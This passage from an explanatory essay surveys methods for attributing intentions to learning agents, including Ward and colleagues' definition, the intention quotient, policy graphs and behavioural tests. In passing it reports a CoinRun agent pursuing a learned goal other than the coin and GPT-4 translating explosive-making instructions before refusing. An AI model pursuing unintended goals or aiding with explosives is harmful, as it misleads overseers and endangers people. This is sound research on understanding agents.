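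Inferring an intention from action values is most convincing when only one kind of event earns a reward. If an agent is rewarded only for coins, a higher value for going left can only mean that it expects more coins there, or expects them sooner or with more certainty. We can then reasonably say that it goes left for the coins. But to draw this conclusion we need to know the reward function, which we can't infer from the weights alone.

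When several events earn rewards, a will in Rehn's sense is directed at the whole action rather than any one result. He accepts that actions with equal values can lead to very different futures, and gives the example of two holidays that promise equal pleasure but would leave different memories.

### Wanted effects and side effects

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a definition of which outcomes an agent intends. Informally, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good were it guaranteed to produce that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. She intends their growth because she would have no reason to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

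In another of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose he values the payment at 10, the loss of the garage and the risk of arrest together at −4, and Alice's anger about the car at −1. Starting the fire is then worth 5 and doing nothing is worth 0, so at T = 1 starting the fire has a weight of 0.993.

Carl also burns down his garage and destroys Alice's car, but he does it because he hates her. The loss of her car is worth 8 to him, his small insurance payment is worth 1, and the fire's other effects are worth −4. So starting the fire is again worth 5, with a weight of 0.993. The table shows what doing nothing would be worth to each man if one of the results were guaranteed without a fire.

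| Guaranteed without a fire | Value of doing nothing for Bob | Value of doing nothing for Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Neither result | 0 | 0 |
| The insurance payment | 10 | 1 |
| The loss of Alice's car | −1 | 8 |

Bob would no longer start the fire if he got the payment anyway, because 10 is more than 5, but he would still start it if Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends the payment and not the loss of the car. Carl would still start the fire if he were paid anyway, but not if the car were certain to be destroyed. He intends the loss of the car, and the payment is a welcome side effect.

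Ward and colleagues' full definition applies to whole policies. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the total reward that the agent expects from its policy.
2. Choose an alternative policy from a list of those it could have followed.
3. Choose a set of outcomes, and a set of circumstances for each. In those circumstances, fix the outcomes as they would have been under the agent's actual policy.
4. Calculate the expected reward of the alternative policy with these outcomes fixed. If it is at least as high as the total from the first step, the fixed outcomes account for the agent's choice of its own policy over the alternative.
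5. Check that no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would have been enough. If none would, the agent intends the outcomes in the set.

The third step allows for several reasons at once. Suppose Alice gives money to charity at a cost of 5 and gets three benefits worth 4 each: she helps people, impresses her friends and pays less tax. Giving is therefore worth 7. If she were guaranteed one of these benefits whether or not she gave, keeping the money would be worth 4, and she would still give. With two guaranteed, keeping it would be worth 8, so she would keep it. Any two benefits therefore form a smallest sufficient set, and since each of the three belongs to such a set, she intends all three. She also gets the charity's newsletter, but she doesn't intend this, because the newsletter is worth nothing to her and so isn't part of any smallest sufficient set.

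The definition also covers means to an end. A robot that must collect beans to make coffee intends to collect them. An intended outcome can be unlikely, too. A robotic surgeon that attempts a dangerous operation intends the patient to survive even if the patient will probably die, because it would not operate if the patient were certain to survive without surgery.

Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues discuss a well-known example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running him over.

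Lawyers would call this kind of intention direct intent. Some legal definitions also include indirect intent, which covers side effects that the person knows are almost certain. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. Bob does intend to destroy the car in this indirect sense. Anyone who attributes an intention to an agent therefore has to say which sense they mean.

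Ward and colleagues built on a 2018 definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. As they describe it, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it acts to influence the matter in question, the outcome is possible under its policy, and no possible outcome is better. They object with the example of a program that recommends videos and earns a reward for the time people spend watching. Users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, which earns the program its highest reward. By the 2018 definition, the program intends people to watch only when they fall asleep, although it can't influence whether they do. The example shows that the outcome an agent most prefers can differ from the one it acts to bring about.

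The softmax weights handle this case correctly. If users fall asleep equally often whatever the program recommends, and this always earns the same reward, it adds the same amount to every action value and has no effect on the weights. But the weights can't separate the results that the agent influences, such as the payment and the loss of the car, because each action value combines them into a single number.

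### How much the agent could have changed

A different approach starts from an event that has already happened, such as a car crash. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare the agent's policy with the policies that would have made the event most and least likely. From each state, they calculate the probability of reaching the event under the agent's policy (P_agent), the highest probability under any allowed policy (P_max) and the lowest (P_min). These give the intention quotient:

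intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The quotient is 1 if the agent makes the event as likely as it can, and 0 if it makes the event as unlikely as it can. The denominator, P_max − P_min, is the scope of agency, which measures how much the agent can affect the outcome.

| | P_min | P_agent | P_max | Scope of agency | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
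| Icy road | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

On the icy road, a crash is almost certain whatever the driver does. If the true value of P_agent were 0.02 lower in both cases, the quotient would fall from 0.8 to 0.775 on the dry road and from 0.8 to 0.4 on the icy one. A slight error in the model can therefore turn apparent intention into apparent indifference when the scope is small. For a sequence of states, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients, giving more weight to states with greater scope.

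One test of the method used a simulated crash in which a car hit a pedestrian. The road was slippery, and a parked truck hid the pedestrian from view. Any verdict required an average scope of at least 0.5. Given that, a quotient of at least 0.75 counted as evidence of intention, and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. The crash had a quotient of 0.73 but a scope of only 0.18, so the method gave no verdict.

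They then varied the conditions, for instance by removing the truck or making the road less slippery. After they added 20 variations, the quotient was 0.84 and the scope had just reached 0.5. Under this method, that was evidence that the driver meant to hit the pedestrian.

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) explains how the simulated driver and two others were designed. The table compares the designs with the results.

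| Driver's design | Scenarios used | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Evidence of intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Inconclusive |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against |

The method ranked the three hand-made drivers correctly, but that is a small test. Cano Córdoba calls the thresholds reasonable but arbitrary. The procedure also keeps adding scenarios until it reaches a verdict or a set limit, so a borderline verdict may depend on when it stops.

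A more basic limitation is that the quotient can't always distinguish a wanted effect from a side effect. If the fire is certain to produce both the payment and the loss of the car, and neither can happen without the fire, the quotient is 1 for both, with a scope of 1. Here it detects something closer to indirect intent. Looking at other situations could help separate the two effects. If Alice had parked down the street and Bob still burned only his garage, his quotient for destroying her car would fall to 0.

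### Intentions from observed behaviour

The method of Cano Córdoba and colleagues requires a model of the environment and the agent's policy. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) use only a record of the agent's actions and the states it reached. They describe each state with a few simple facts, such as whether the agent is holding soup. They then count how often each action and next state follow each state, and use these counts to build a network of probabilities called a policy graph.

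An observer next proposes a desire, which is something the agent might want, and defines it by a set of states and an action. In Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver onion soup, the desire to deliver soup is fulfilled when the agent uses the "interact" action while facing the serving counter with soup in hand. The strength of an intention in a given state is the probability that the agent will fulfil the desire from there. If the agent picks up the soup with probability 0.9 and then delivers it with probability 0.8, and there is no other way to succeed, the strength is 0.72.

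The observer also sets a commitment threshold, the lowest probability that counts as an intention. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent in this example intends to deliver soup, but with a threshold of 0.8 it doesn't. With a low threshold, the observer can explain more of the agent's behaviour but makes more false attributions. In one state of the game, an agent had a 0.82 chance of delivering soup, and the observer could use the graph to list the moves by which it was likely to do so.

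The method can also provide evidence against an observer's guess about what an agent wants. In one kitchen, an agent never reached a state in which it could fulfil any of the proposed desires, so the graph did not explain its behaviour.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that a policy graph can't be used to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, because it contains only statistics about what did happen. It therefore can't be used to tell a purpose from a side effect. If each soup delivery also gets rid of a dish, an observer could propose that the agent wants to get rid of dishes. This desire would be defined by the same states and action as the desire to deliver soup, so both would get the same score.

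The graph doesn't compare the agent with alternatives either. An agent that acted at random would probably deliver some soup eventually, and adding up all the possible paths to a delivery could give it a high score. (The calculation stops following a path once its contribution becomes very small, which limits this problem.)

### Ability and liking

A low action value can mean either that the agent doesn't care much about a result or that the agent is unlikely to achieve it. Rehn's prisoner, who badly wants to escape but expects to fail, has a low value for trying, and so does a prisoner who is content to stay.

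Comparing learning agents can cause the same confusion. Suppose each of three agents can reach the end of a level by jumping across a gap to a treasure or by taking a longer route worth 5. A failed jump is worth 0.

| Agent | Chance of landing the jump | Value of landing | Value of jumping | Weight of jumping at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 0.119 |
| Y | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0.982 |
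| Z | 0.9 | 3.33 | 3 | 0.119 |

X and Y value the treasure equally, but their weights differ because X jumps badly. Z jumps as well as Y but cares less about the treasure, which gives it a weight similar to X's.

To separate ability from liking, a researcher has to split the action value into its parts:

value of jumping = chance of success × value of success + chance of failure × value of failure

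She can estimate the chance of success by making each agent jump many times or by using one of the methods Cruz and colleagues developed for robots. She can also place each agent on the far side of the gap and read its state value there to see how much it values landing. If the agents learned from different reward functions, their values lack a common unit, so she should compare landing with the long route within each agent. X and Y value landing twice as much as the long route, while Z values it only two-thirds as much.

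An agent can also be wrong about its ability, for instance after some early bad luck. Its intentions depend on the chance of success it has learned to expect, so the researcher should check that the stored value agrees with the trials before using the trials to explain that value.

The intention quotient also mixes what an agent is trying to do with how well it can do it. Suppose X tries to make the jump every time and lands it 30% of the time, while the best possible policy lands it 95% of the time and the worst never does. X's quotient is 0.32, which falls between Cano Córdoba and colleagues' thresholds and so is inconclusive, even though X is trying as hard as it can. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also point out that an agent may intend an outcome and still fall short of the best policy because its training ended early, it was balancing several goals, or it learned in an environment slightly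 different from the real one.

### Supplying the outcome anyway

The most direct test of an intention is to provide the outcome the agent supposedly intends and see whether its behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues use this test in a behavioural version of their definition, which doesn't require knowing the agent's rewards. They prove that it agrees with the original if the agent finds the best policy after every change to its environment and departs from an alternative only for a strictly higher reward. Real agents meet these conditions only approximately.

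They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent had trained with coins in many places. It stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of it, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

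Ward and colleagues also tested the language model GPT-4. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it began giving hints about a long yellow fruit. The hints stopped when the user mentioned a banana without prompting, but continued when the user suggested an apple instead. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Concluding from this change that GPT-4 had intended to teach him could be a mistake, because the added sentence may have made it recognise what the instructions were for or give more weight to avoiding harm. The method works only if the researcher changes the outcome and nothing else that affects the agent's choice. These conversations were illustrative and did not measure how often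 the method gives the right answer.

The softmax weights can make the test more sensitive for agents that store action values. Suppose a greedy agent values A at 10 and B at 5, and supplying an outcome lowers A's value to 7. The agent still takes A, but the log-odds of A over B at T = 1 fall from 5 to 2, so the outcome accounted for 3 units of A's original 5-unit advantage. A researcher who looked only at behaviour could miss that the outcome was one of several reasons for taking A.

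This works only if the change affects the agent's stored values. An agent that has never learned what happens when the coin is already collected may keep the same values and carry on, even if it was originally acting to get the coin, so it may need further training first. The researcher also has to make the intended outcome unnecessary, because an agent that gets a reward for every coin will still have a reason to fetch the next one.

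### Blocked routes and different situations

An agent that is aiming at an outcome should usually look for another way to reach it when its first route is blocked. GPT-4 did something like this when the user said "apple". Cano Córdoba defines such commitment precisely. From some point onwards, the agent's intention quotient must stay above a threshold for as long as the outcome remains possible and is not yet practically certain. The agent may give up once success becomes too unlikely, because stopping when all the routes are closed doesn't show that it never cared about the outcome.

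The softmax weights help to predict what the agent will do when its route is blocked. If its best action is unavailable and the other values don't change, a greedy agent takes the action with the next highest weight. A successful prediction supports a claim about the agent's action values, but it supports a claim about its aim only if the remaining routes lead to different outcomes. In the maze with the coin and the exit, a researcher could block the left door and open two new ones, one leading only to a coin and the other only to an exit. If the agent has learned what lies behind both doors, its choice between them is evidence of its aim. If both doors led to rooms with a coin and an exit, going through either one would show very little about which it was after.

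Agreement across many situations may not reveal an agent's intention either. Researchers can check for it by computing the weights for thousands of states without running the agent again. But in CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end, a high weight for moving right is equally consistent with wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end. Checking more of these states doesn't help distinguish the two goals. A single level with the coin on the left is more informative, provided that the agent can recognise the coin there.

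### Whether behaviour is enough

If an agent passes all of these tests, some would say it has the intention, while others would say it only behaves as if it did.

Cano Córdoba discusses a self-driving car that misreads 30 km/h speed limits as 80. It speeds up whenever it enters a slow zone, so it appears to speed on purpose. Examining its beliefs would show that it is trying to drive at the legal limit. He accepts that his method would misjudge the car's beliefs, but argues that it would still be useful for holding someone accountable. Other road users face the same danger from this car as from one that speeds deliberately, and the fault is systematic.

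Someone who thinks intentions depend on beliefs, as in the case of Louis and his uncle, will not accept this answer. But more tests could settle the case of the car. If the researcher radioed it the correct limit and it slowed down, that would suggest a misreading. Many such disagreements are therefore about how many tests someone has run.

The harder question is whether two agents that would respond identically to every possible test could still have different intentions. Cano Córdoba and colleagues relate their work to a debate in the philosophy of mind. In the view they associate with W. V. Quine, an agent's own reasoning is enough to explain its actions. In the view they associate with Donald Davidson, an interpreter has to bring in outside information under a "Principle of Charity". They place themselves on Davidson's side because they judge the agent against a world model they built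 themselves.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give a practical defence of attributing intentions to agents. They argue that people constantly do so when they watch agents act, and that a measured probability is less likely to mislead them than an impression from a few examples. Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan's warning against using words such as "believes" and "intends" for AI systems, and offer their behavioural definition as a way to use such words precisely.

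Inspecting the internals of an agent that learns action values may not resolve the dispute. Some older AI programs store their intentions explicitly, so a programmer can read them in the code. A basic Q-learning agent stores only a number for each action in each state, and none of these numbers identifies the coin as its goal. Someone who requires an internal representation of the goal would have to deny that this agent intends to get the coin, even if it went after the coin wherever it was and stopped once it had it, whereas someone who accepts a behavioural standard would say that it does, based on how it responded to the tests.
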